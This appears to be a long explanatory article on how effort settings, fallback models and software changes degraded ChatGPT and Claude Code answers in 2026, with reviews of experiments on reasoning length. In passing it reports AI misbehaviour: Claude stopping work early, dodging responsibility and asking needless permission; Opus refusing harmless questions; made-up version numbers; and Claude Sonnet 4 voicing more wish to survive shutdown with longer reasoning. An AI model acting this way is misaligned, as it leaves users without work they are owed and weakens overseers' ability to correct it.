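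The accountant might wrongly blame busy servers, or think that the assistant had lost track of a long conversation. Long conversations can make answers worse and are also the most likely to exhaust an allowance, so the two causes are hard to separate. People may also send the most messages when they are struggling with a problem. The switch to the smaller model would then tend to happen when they most need the better one.

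OpenAI has since removed some of these switches. Free and Go users have had unlimited text chats since August 2026, though with the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. In September, OpenAI stopped moving Plus and Pro subscribers to a mini model when they reached their voice conversation limit.

OpenAI currently tells users who reach a Thinking limit in text chats that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model", but does not specify whether a switch will happen or which model will answer. By contrast, OpenAI's *Luna Reserve in Codex and ChatGPT Work* names a fallback model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which selected accounts can use for extra messages after their regular usage runs out.

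The point at which users reach a limit can also change. In late November 2026, OpenAI corrected a mistake in how it metered GPT-6.2. Barlow (2026), in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*, reported that paying users could now reach their limits up to 40% faster. At that rate, an allowance that used to last seven days would run out after five. A subscriber whose plan switches models at the limit could then start getting weaker answers partway through the week, despite doing the same work as the week before.

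## Claude Code's effort settings in 2026

In the spring of 2026, many programmers who used Claude Code became convinced that Claude had got worse. The menu still showed the same models when the complaints began. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, Anthropic traced the problem to three changes it had made to the software around the models: a lower default effort level, a bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, but not developers whose own software called the models directly.

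### The default drops to medium

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Code ran it at high effort by default and switched to adaptive thinking, which left the amount of reasoning to the model. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, dated the switch to February 9 in a Hacker News reply posted as bcherny, and wrote that adaptive thinking tends to work better than the fixed thinking budgets it replaced. Users could turn it off, but only through a configuration variable that most had probably never heard of.

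At high effort, Opus 4.6 occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and these long turns used up much of the user's allowance. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks, avoided the longest waits and gave "slightly lower intelligence". On March 4 the company made medium the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. (Cherny gave the date as March 3 in his reply.) Cherny gave the numeric value of medium as 85 and called it a sweet spot between intelligence, speed and cost for most users.

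Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. One commenter under Cherny's reply said they had learned of the new default only after output quality "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day of work.

"Slightly lower" and "nosedived" can both be accurate. If medium effort matches high effort on the routine 90% of tasks, but success on the hardest 10% falls from 80% to 60%, the average over all tasks drops by only two percentage points. A programmer who does only hard tasks would see failures double, from 20 in every 100 to 40. Anthropic did not publish the scores behind "slightly", so outsiders cannot check how uneven the loss was.

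Anthropic first responded by making the setting easier to see. It added a notice at startup and an effort selector, and it brought back "ultrathink", a keyword that raises effort for a single message. The keyword also caused some confusion because, as Cherny explained, it sets effort to high, and Claude Code had a higher level called max. Another commenter noticed that typing "ultrathink" while already at max would apparently lower the effort.

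Most users stayed on medium anyway. On April 7, after more complaints, Anthropic restored high as the default and called the March change "the wrong tradeoff". Opus 4.7, released later that month, had an even higher default in Claude Code, xhigh.

The people who complained may not have been representative of all users. Those who stayed on medium may have liked the faster answers or ignored the notices, and Anthropic's account does not separate the two groups. There is still a good reason to set the default too high rather than too low. Users notice when a simple edit takes two minutes and can look for a way to shorten the wait, but they may never suspect the effort setting when they get a poor answer at medium.

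### The bug that deleted earlier reasoning

The second change, on March 26, also left Claude with less reasoning to work from, though it didn't involve the effort level. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation history so that on later turns Claude has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to trim this record for sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.

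The purpose was to reduce the cost of resuming an idle conversation. Anthropic temporarily stores the processed form of a conversation, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. After a period of inactivity it discards the stored copy, and the next request must reprocess the whole conversation. Removing old reasoning at that point would leave less to process. The software was meant to do this once, when the user came back, and then keep all new reasoning as usual.

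Anthropic intended the software to drop Claude's earlier reasoning once after a long break in a session, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session. For example, a programmer might ask Claude to repair a payment system. In the morning, Claude concludes that it must leave one file alone because the refund service depends on it. When the programmer returns from a seventy-minute lunch and sends a request, the software drops the morning's reasoning. Claude works out the refund problem again, but the software drops that reasoning too as soon as a newer block replaces it. A few turns later, Claude can see its edits but not the reasons for them, and it may well change the file it had twice decided to leave alone.

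The problem got worse if the programmer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, because the software treated the message as a new turn and discarded the reasoning from the current one. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

The bug probably also explains a separate complaint, that usage limits were running out too fast. Each deletion changed the conversation, so it no longer matched the stored copy and the server had to process the text again, which Anthropic believes drained people's allowances. This extra processing is also evidence against the theory that the bug was a disguised way to save computing power.

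Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10, in version 2.1.101 of Claude Code. It has not said how much the bug lowered the quality of the work or how many sessions it affected.

### The instruction to write less

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16. The model tends to be wordy, which the company says makes it smarter on hard problems but also uses more tokens. To shorten its output, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail.

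The instruction did not mention reasoning or change the effort level, but in combination with other changes to the prompt, it hurt the quality of the code. It applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 as well as to the new model. One possible explanation is that the text Claude writes between tool calls helps it with later steps. Before an edit, Claude may write out what it has found in a file and what it plans to do, and that text becomes part of the input for the next step. A limit of 25 words leaves little room for this. Anthropic did not say whether this was the cause.

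After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests on each version. One test showed that one of the lines caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed that line on April 20. This is the only effect in the episode for which Anthropic has published a figure. A 3% drop would lower a score of 80 to about 77. An individual programmer would be very unlikely to notice that in four days of work, so either the instruction reduced performance by more than 3% on some kinds of task, or many of the complaints from those days had other causes.

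### Why it looked like one long decline

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models | What users noticed | Effect Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code felt less intelligent | "Slightly lower intelligence" on most tasks, no figure |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices, limits reached sooner | No figure |
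| Instruction to write less | April 16 to 20 | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 | Worse code | 3% drop on one test |

Only the first two of the three changes overlapped, from March 26 to April 7. Between April 10 and April 16, none of them was active for people who had installed the fix. But each change reached a different group of users at a different time, and Anthropic says the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

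Three invented programmers show how this could happen. Ana uses the default settings and finishes each job in one sitting, so her results get worse on March 4 and recover on April 7. Ben set effort to high long ago and leaves his session idle during long lunches. He notices no change until March 26, when Claude starts becoming forgetful every afternoon, which lasts two weeks. Chloe also chose high effort but never leaves a session idle, so nothing changes for her until the new instruction arrives on April 16.

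If the three compare their experiences on a forum, they will agree that Claude has gotten worse but on little else. Ana says that raising the effort level solved the problem, while Ben, who was on high all along, says that it does nothing. Both are right about their own sessions. A reader of the forum sees complaints from early March to late April that no single cause explains, and could reasonably suspect that Anthropic had quietly weakened the model.

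Claude Code was also changing quickly. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists one version on April 17 and another on April 18. Programmers who compared one week's work with the next were often comparing two versions of the software as well.

### How the changes got past Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's tests failed in a different way each time. For the default effort level, they showed that medium effort scored lower, but Anthropic judged the loss acceptable in return for speed and was wrong about what its customers wanted. More testing of the same kind would not have helped much, because the mistake was in how Anthropic weighed the result.

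The bug, by contrast, went undetected through reviews by people and by software, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle for over an hour, which an automated test would be unlikely to cover unless its designer had thought of that case. Two unrelated changes also hid it. One was an internal-only experiment with message queuing. The other was a change to how Claude Code displayed thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

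Later, the company ran its AI code reviewer on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. The company already knew the change contained a bug, so this test doesn't measure how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in ordinary use.

Anthropic tested the instruction to write less internally for several weeks and found no problems. The tests were too narrow, and the 3% drop appeared only when Anthropic ran a broader set.

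User reports could have filled these gaps, but when Anthropic began looking into them in early March, it could not at first tell them apart from the usual variation in feedback. Its own staff had not noticed the problems, partly because many of them used a build meant for testing new features. The company has since promised to have more staff use the public version, to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to introduce any change that might reduce intelligence gradually.

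### The dispute over thinking depth

The best-known outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. On April 2 she filed a complaint on Claude Code's public issue page, saying the tool had been unusable for complex engineering since the February updates. The complaint drew more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to VibecodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Laurenzo had analyzed logs from 6,852 sessions, containing 17,871 blocks of thinking and 234,760 tool calls. Her most quoted finding was that the depth of Claude's thinking had already fallen by about 67% by late February.

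Cherny replied that hidden reasoning had probably distorted the measure. Claude Code had begun to use a setting, with February 12 in its name, that hides thinking from the display. He said this changed only what users saw. But the transcripts stored on a user's computer also no longer contained the raw thinking, so anyone who analyzed those files could wrongly conclude that the model had thought less.

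This is a fair objection to any estimate that relies on stored reasoning text, but it doesn't refute the estimate. Cherny wrote that the setting was "likely influencing" the analysis, and he did not give Anthropic's figure for how much reasoning the model had done before and after. Anthropic bills for reasoning tokens, so it could have produced one.

Cherny also named two changes that could have actually reduced thinking, adaptive thinking on February 9 and the medium default in early March. The medium default came too late to explain a fall that was complete by the end of February. The remaining explanations are adaptive thinking and the hidden text, and how much each contributed is unknown. A fall caused by adaptive thinking would not necessarily mean worse work, since the average also drops when the model stops reasoning about trivial steps. The 67% figure is therefore weak evidence about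 quality, whichever side is right about the measurement.

Laurenzo's other measures are more informative, because they count things Claude did and don't depend on visible reasoning. Claw Times, a small site that relayed The Register's reporting, gives two of them. The average number of times Claude read code before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. Laurenzo's group also used a script to catch Claude stopping too early, avoiding responsibility for a problem or asking for needless permission. The script detected no instances before March 8, then about ten a day through the end of the month. Claude also rewrote whole files more often when a small edit would have done. According to LeadDev, Laurenzo concluded that Claude had shifted away from a "research-first" way of working.

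One would expect these symptoms from lower effort, which in Claude Code means less reading and checking as well as less reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), Claude at lower effort would also rather ask the user for context than spend tokens finding it. An Anthropic training page lists missed instructions and long jobs that stop before they are finished as signs that the effort level is too low.

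The dates also fit, since March 8 is four days after the default fell to medium. That makes the March change a more plausible cause of this part of the decline than the February updates that Laurenzo blamed in her title. But the evidence is one group's before-and-after comparison, and the group's work may also have changed. A count of zero before March 8 is also weak evidence unless the same script was already running then.

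Lower effort cannot explain all the complaints, because some of the people who complained had never used medium effort. One of them sent Cherny the identifiers of five bad sessions. Cherny read the transcripts and confirmed from Anthropic's records that every request had been sent at high effort. He reported that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, including a version number for a payment service's API and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested turning it off temporarily.

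This comes closer than any other evidence from that spring to linking a careless answer to the amount of reasoning behind it. The effort level was high throughout, but the model's own choice of how much to reason produced both careful and careless turns within the same sessions. However, the sample is small, and the user who sent the sessions picked them because they went badly. Cherny did not say how many turns without reasoning were fine, and there may have been many. The same user switched adaptive thinking off and reported similar poor results straight away, while another commenter said that turning it off made a huge difference.

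Cherny's two replies, hours apart, also gave different explanations. He first attributed most of the problem to the display and to a default that users could change. He later acknowledged a possible fault in adaptive thinking that the effort setting did not prevent. Anthropic's April 23 account doesn't include adaptive thinking among the causes or mention whether the investigation Cherny had promised found anything.

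Users on Reddit also complained that Claude Code was delegating tasks to Haiku, Anthropic's small and cheap model, and that the company had not addressed this (InfoQ, 2026). Claude Code can hand parts of a job to sub-agents, which are separate model runs that return their results to the main one. If the users were right, an answer labeled Opus could have come partly from a weaker model, whatever the effort level.

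### Whether Anthropic told its users

Many users accused Anthropic of lowering the default effort level without saying so. Fortune (2026) reported on April 14 that they felt the company had not highlighted the change. Anthropic and Cherny say that a dialog in Claude Code explained it at the time. Cherny added that the dialog let users opt out, and that Claude Code displayed the effort level the first few times they opened it afterwards. When Axios asked about the complaints for *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), the company pointed to a March 6 post on X in which Cherny told users how to change the setting.

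The claim that the default was changed silently is therefore literally wrong, but the complaint behind it has some merit. Busy people dismiss dialogs, and users had to judge the tradeoff in this one before they had seen its effects. When the work got worse, perhaps a week later, they could easily miss the connection. Anthropic's experience supports this, since most users stayed on medium even after the extra notices, and the company then concluded that medium had been the wrong choice for them.

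The charge is stronger for the other two changes. In its account, Anthropic mentions a dialog only for the effort level. Users had no comparable warning that the software would start trimming old reasoning, or that a new line in the system prompt would limit how much Claude wrote. InfoQ quoted a user who called it deceptive for a company to publish test scores obtained with one system prompt and then change the prompt, and who asked for at least a notice. With such a notice, Chloe, the invented programmer whose trouble began on April 16, could have compared the date of the change with her own experience.

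Opinions also differ about why Anthropic lowered the default. Anthropic later emphasized the long waits. Cherny had earlier said, according to Fortune, that users had complained about Claude using too many tokens per task. These reasons are compatible, since long reasoning causes both problems. Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power or was saving it for Mythos, its more powerful model. Anthropic denied this to Axios, though InfoQ reports that it told Fortune that "compute is a constraint across the entire industry". Lower effort would have saved computing power whatever the motive, so the saving is no evidence either way.

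Users may have been angriest about the weeks they spent without a clear answer. In a second article on April 24, Fortune (2026) described users who felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response and several who said they had canceled their subscriptions. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that the published account was a constructive step but had come about seven weeks after the first change. Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits as an apology.

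### The August experiment with the effort scale

Anthropic has promised to introduce risky changes gradually, which means that during a rollout, two people with the same model, version and setting can get different treatment. A dispute over such a difference began in August 2026, when a developer reported that Claude Code was presenting the "high" setting to the model as the number 10. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, replied that the company was testing a different numerical scale and that performance had not changed.

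BriefTea's *Why Claude AI's 'high effort' now feels 'low'* (2026), a sixty-word news brief, still repeated the alarming version of the story. It stated on August 23 that "high" now performed like the old "low" for some users. It said the change affected Claude Code versions 2.1.236 and later, but not older versions or the model Opus 5. It gave no measurements, so its claim about performance has little weight by itself.

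In the spring, Cherny described medium effort on Opus 4.6 as 85, and high effort is now 10. A reader comparing the two numbers would naturally conclude that high is now a small fraction of what medium used to be.

That conclusion holds only if both numbers belong to the same scale. If a thermometer's reading changes from 50 to 10, it may only have been switched from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The old scale also wasn't a simple measure of quantity, since medium was 85, which could hardly have been a percentage of the maximum reasoning in any ordinary sense. And Cherny's figure was for one model in the spring, while the numbers behind the levels may differ between models, as the amount of thinking does.

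The effort value has an effect only because Anthropic trained the model to respond to it. As Anthropic's July guide explains, that learned response is part of the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and a request cannot change. A model trained only on the old scale would therefore respond to new values as if they were old ones, like someone reading a thermometer without knowing that its units had changed. Given a 10, it would probably do very little work.

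If Shihipar is right, the model that received the 10 must have learned what 10 means on the new scale. Anthropic could have trained one model on both scales or given the test group a version trained on the new one. Either is plausible because Anthropic designs the scale and the training together, and it would have little reason to deliberately send a finished model an unfamiliar number. On the public evidence, a change of scale is the more likely explanation. The claim that high effort had become low effort seems to rest mostly on 10 looking like a small number.

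The claim that performance has not changed is stronger than the claim that only the scale has changed, and it needs its own evidence. A model may respond to a new scale in almost the same way as to the old one and still reason somewhat less at a given level. In April, Anthropic had been confident about the instruction to write less after weeks of testing, but a broader test then found the 3% drop. The company was running an experiment, which suggests that it wanted to check whether the two scales were equivalent.

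If Anthropic assigned users to the two scales at random, data from the experiment would settle the matter. The company could compare the average number of reasoning tokens at "high" in each group, and the share of tasks completed. Equal figures would support Shihipar, while a large gap would support the developers who felt they were getting less than they should.

An outsider could make a rougher comparison by running the same tasks many times at high effort on both 2.1.237 and an unaffected version of Claude Code, then comparing the token counts. But the versions may differ in their system prompts and tools as well as their effort scales, and an outsider may not know which group an account belongs to. Someone who ran the comparison from an account outside the test would find no difference and might wrongly tell other users that they had imagined it.

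## Experiments on reasoning length and answer quality

Experiments only partly support the assumption, shared by both sides of the Claude Code disputes, that a model gives worse answers when it reasons less. Raising the effort level can nearly triple a model's score on very hard programming tasks, but may hardly change its score on questions about pictures. Longer reasoning made answers worse on a few tasks that researchers designed for that purpose. Whether a user notices a cut in effort can therefore depend on the kind of work they are doing.

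### Why long answers are often the wrong ones

Comparing answers produced with long reasoning to those produced with short reasoning can give a misleading picture of how reasoning length affects quality, because models tend to reason longer on harder questions and also get more of those questions wrong.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It reasons briefly on the easy ones and gets 95 right. It reasons at length on the hard ones and gets 60 right, but would have gotten only 40 right with brief reasoning. Someone who reads the logs will find that 95% of the short answers were right but only 60% of the long ones, and may conclude that long reasoning causes mistakes. If the company then ended long reasoning, right answers would drop from 155 to 135. A user who notices that an assistant's slowest answers are often its worst can draw the same wrong conclusion.

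Researchers can avoid the problem by giving a model the same questions at several settings. *s1* (2025), a paper by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, did this with a fixed set of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. At the longest setting, about 7,320 thinking tokens, the model solved 57% of the problems. Every method the researchers tried for lengthening the reasoning eventually stopped helping or reached a technical limit.

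When a test uses the same questions at every effort setting, question difficulty can't explain the differences in results. But the setting may change more than the length of the reasoning. In Claude Code, it also affects how many files Claude reads, so a better score at high effort may come partly from the extra reading.

A second method is to ask the same question several times at one setting and sort the answers by length. Each question contributes one answer to the shortest group, one to the next shortest, and so on, so the groups are equally difficult. However, the groups can still differ in how many early mistakes they contain. If a model makes a mistake early in a logic puzzle, it may run into a contradiction, spend thousands of tokens trying to resolve it, and still get the answer wrong. In that case, the mistake caused both the length and the wrong answer, and cutting the reasoning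 short would not have helped.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning did harm

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used both methods in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. Test-time compute is the computation a model does while producing an answer, and inverse scaling means that results get worse as the amount increases. The researchers built tasks where they expected this to happen and tested nine models from 2025 on them, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1.

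In the first version of each experiment, the researchers controlled reasoning length. They told Claude and the open-weight models how many tokens to use and added phrases ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink". For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. The models complied only loosely, but larger requests produced longer reasoning on average. In the second version, the prompt mentioned no budget, and the researchers collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length.

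The simplest task begins with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. In between, the researchers inserted up to five distractors, irrelevant passages that look as if they might matter. Some were statements about probabilities and others were Python code. A much harder task used zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who has which job, house or pet.

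As reasoning got longer, accuracy changed as follows:

| Task | Who set the length | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with probability statements | Researchers | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Fairly stable | No severe fall |
| Counting, with probability statements | Model | Fell by a similar amount | Fell slightly | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
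| Counting, with Python code | Researchers | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Rose | No clear change |
| Counting, with Python code | Model | Fell, but less | Rose with one distractor, unclear with more | No clear change |
| Zebra puzzles | Researchers | Rose, fell, then recovered | Mostly unclear | Fell |
| Zebra puzzles | Model | Fell | Fell | Fell the most |

The most reliable results are for Claude Opus 4 on the counting task. It got almost every question right without reasoning, but got at least one in ten wrong when the researchers asked for long reasoning on the same questions.

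R1's drop from 70% to 30% is larger but is weaker evidence that length causes errors, because it appeared only when R1 chose its own reasoning length. Confusion that made R1 both reason longer and answer wrongly would produce the same pattern. For a similar contrast in the zebra puzzles, Gema and colleagues suggest instead that a model is more prone to overthinking when it has no imposed budget. The data fit either explanation. On the zebra puzzles, R1 also got worse when the researchers set the length, so length itself is more likely to be the cause there.

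The reasoning text gives some idea of what went wrong. On the counting task, models typically focused on the irrelevant passages, considered the simple answer for a while, then went back to the distractors. This seemed to reflect a tendency to use everything in the prompt, which is often useful. On the zebra puzzles, the model worked through the clues in order in the shortest answers, while in the longest it tried one hypothesis after another and kept returning to deductions it had already made.

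OpenAI's models were better at ignoring distractors but had trouble with questions that resembled famous problems. Gema and colleagues wrote a version of the birthday paradox, a puzzle about how likely it is that two people in a room share a birthday. Their version gave the usual probability and then asked how many rooms there were, which is simply one. Models often recognized the paradox and started on the complicated solution. o3 did better when the researchers added distractors, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognize.

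In a third task, closer to ordinary office work, the models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives, such as how long they studied and slept. Study hours were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours when it didn't reason, but with more reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. A reader would find this error hard to catch, because an argument that stress affects grades sounds sensible. Results for the other models were mixed, and Qwen3-32B improved with longer reasoning. Giving the models eight or sixteen examples of students with known grades largely fixed the problem.

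Reasoning length also changed how one model described itself. When asked about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 showed no wish to survive in 60% of its answers with little reasoning and 47% with a lot. The share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and hardly changed for R1. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend, so the effect seems specific to Claude Sonnet 4 and this subject.

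These findings show that longer reasoning can do harm, but not that it usually does. Gema and colleagues designed most of the tasks to expose particular faults, and they acknowledge that the tasks are artificial. They also found that accuracy on several standard arithmetic tests stayed high however long the models reasoned.

### Evidence from newer models

There appears to be no full rerun of these tests on 2026 models. Later work has covered parts of them.

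*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the finding about distractors, although its models also date from 2025. The researchers added irrelevant material to the prompts of eleven existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 62.5 with an unrelated chat history, and to 48.0 with passages written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. When the prompts contained irrelevant material, accuracy fell as the reasoning got longer.

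Given the chat history result, a user who changes the subject in a long conversation may get a worse answer because of the earlier messages. They could easily mistake this for a drop in effort. If they then raise the effort level, the extra reasoning may make the answers even worse.

The fault that o3 showed on familiar puzzles still occurs in current models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 short questions that most people find easy. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or had accepted a false premise. The researchers did not test whether longer reasoning makes this fault more common.

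Their results count against the broader idea that extra reasoning spoils easy questions. Higher effort made answers more reliable in most of their comparisons and made no clear difference in the rest. But the questions test single, simple skills, and a model that does well on them may still do poorly when it has to deal with pages of irrelevant text.

Length did directly cause one kind of failure. At maximum effort, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 reasoned for so long on 2% of its attempts that it reached its output limit before answering.

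### Where more effort pays off

The largest published gains come from long, difficult work. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026), an Anthropic guide for developers, reports results for Claude Fable 5 on the 50 hardest tasks of FrontierCode, a programming test. The model scored 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at max, or roughly 6 and 15 tasks out of 50. The score rose 2.7 times, while the cost per task rose 3.5 times, from $5.35 to $19.00.

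Claude Fable 5.1 gained less on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. It scored about 53% at low effort, for $0.30 a question, and about 61% at max, for $2.23. Moving up to max from the level below raised the score by about half a point, which Martin notes is within the normal variation between runs. It also raised the cost by 46%, which implies that the level below max costs about $1.53 a question.

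OpenAI's models show a similar bend. *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, a blog post, gives scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests. The last column here follows from the post's figures:

| Effort level | Index score | Cost per task | Points gained per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 51 | $0.18 | |
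| Medium | 56 | $0.29 | 45 |
| High | 57 | $0.43 | 7 |
| Xhigh | 59 | $0.63 | 10 |
| Max | 61 | $0.95 | 6 |

The post recommends high effort and places the bend there, but in these numbers the sharpest drop in value comes one step earlier, after medium. The scores are whole numbers, so the later values are rough. At max, GPT-5.6 Sol thinks for about 146 seconds before it starts to write. Many people would not wait that long for an answer to an everyday question, as OpenAI found with its router.

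Some tasks gain almost nothing from even the first increases in reasoning effort. When Martin had Claude Code look for savings on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, one change was to run Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort. Thinking tokens fell by about 84%, and accuracy changed by less than a point. An index that averages many tests hides such differences between tasks, so a "slightly lower" score in Claude Code could feel like a collapse to users whose tasks were affected most.

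A better model can also make up for lower effort. On CursorBench 3.2, another programming test, Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. OpenAI tells developers that its cheaper GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra, can often perform about as well as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 if they use more computation per answer. It is therefore hard to tell from the quality of an answer which mode produced it, since a small model that reasons for a long time and a large one that hardly reasons can give similarly good answers.

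The curves also depend on the test setup. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 with a chart of cost and performance at different effort levels on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web. It later replaced the chart because the method used was simpler than Anthropic's standard one and underestimated the model's performance. The corrected version allowed up to 10 million tokens. A model that reaches its token limit gains little from a higher effort level, so a tight limit can make a curve flatten too early.

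### Average accuracy and repeated tries

Most of these scores are averages. An average of 90% could mean that a model always fails the same tenth of the questions, or that it fails each question one time in ten. In the first case, asking one of those questions again produces the same wrong answer, which looks like confirmation. In the second, asking again usually produces the right answer, and the user may wonder what changed.

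Kelly and colleagues designed their test to separate the two. Each model answered every question six times. They then calculated the chance that four tries, picked at random from the six, would all be right. If c of the six tries are right, that chance is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to pick four items out of n. A model that gets a question right five times out of six has an average accuracy of 83% on it. It has a 100% chance of at least one success in four tries, because only one of the six was wrong. But its chance of four successes is only 5/15, or 33%.

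Each group of four questions had an original and three variants with different names or a different layout but the same logic. The strictest score is the chance of getting all four questions right on all four tries, or sixteen right answers out of sixteen.

Small differences in average accuracy become large ones on the strict measure. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 97.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 91.2%, but their strict scores were 92.4% and 63.0%. Some of Opus's shortfall came from refusing harmless questions, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its strict score by about four points.

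Astra scored much higher on the strict measure than its 97.8% accuracy would suggest, because its errors clustered on a few questions that it almost always got wrong. If the errors had fallen at random, it would have gotten sixteen answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model never got right, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right.

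These error rates are not typical because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower score than the best models get on a single try. Nobody measured how consistent the human testers were.

Higher reasoning effort mainly made the models more consistent. At both low and high effort, they could solve almost every group of questions at least once in sixteen tries. But from low to high effort, the chance of being right in all sixteen tries rose from 63.1% to 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and from 35.3% to 67.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, it rose from 8.0% with no thinking to 44.7% at high effort, and the low setting provided 78% of that improvement.

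Lower effort therefore made the models less reliable on these tasks without removing their abilities. This helps explain why users have such trouble tracing a change in effort. If an assistant lost an ability, it would fail every time, and users could agree on what was missing. A less consistent assistant fails occasionally at things it did properly the day before, which also happens by chance when effort has not changed.

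Similar models can differ widely in how much their scores depend on effort. On the strict measure, GPT-6 Astra scored only 2.5 percentage points lower at low effort than at extra-high effort, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored at least 18 points lower. By subtraction, the older model scored about 81% at low effort and the newer one at most about 74%. The upgrade made the model more reliable at extra-high effort but seems to have made it less reliable at low effort. In a product, users at different effort levels could then disagree about the new version, as in Claude Code.

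Rewording a question is also a poor test of what went wrong. Among the best twelve models, most groups with any failures had them on only one of the four questions, so changing a name or the order of the clauses was often enough to get a right answer. A user who gets a better reply after rewording a question will naturally credit the new wording. Sometimes that is correct, because many models failed on the same variant. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one. In other cases, retrying the original wording would have worked just as well.

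### Images, facts and web searches

Extra reasoning improves performance much less on visual tasks than on mathematical and symbolic ones. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. About 73% of the wrong answers in the study were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow pointed.

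A likely reason is that the model reasons from what it has already taken from the image. If it has registered six mugs where there are seven, longer reasoning still starts from six. The models in this test had no tools. A model that could crop and enlarge part of the image might gain more from higher effort, because it could look again.

Visual errors are also hard to spot. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Someone who asks an assistant to count the chairs in a photograph of a hall will probably not check the count.

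Recall of facts is similar in principle. A model can work out a sum it has never seen, but not the birthday of an obscure politician. Longer reasoning might help it reject a wrong guess that conflicts with something else it knows, or it might help it build a case for that guess. *Effort is a trade, not a dial*, a practical guide for developers, reports that Google recommends minimal or low thinking for retrieving facts. It also describes an experiment on summaries in which overall quality scores stayed flat while factual grounding got worse. This second-hand account deserves only modest weight, but if the effect is real, rereading a summary will not reveal it, because the text reads as well as before.

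The right response to a question that has no answer is to say so. AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection of such questions, found that models trained to reason were worse at declining to answer than comparable models without that training. This compares differently trained models, so it doesn't show what happens when one model reasons for longer. Comparing how often two companies' models guess has the same weakness. To isolate the effect of effort, a tester would have to give one model the same unanswerable questions at several effort levels and count how often it declined at each.

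In web research, an assistant is often limited more by missing information than by too little reasoning. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research agents, reports in *How Much Does Deep Research Cost?* that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.1% on the company's own web research test at low effort and 55% at high effort. High effort raised the cost per task from $0.24 to $0.55 and the time from a little over two minutes to about six. FutureSearch gives no margin of error for this comparison, and with around 150 tasks, a two-point gap could be due to chance.

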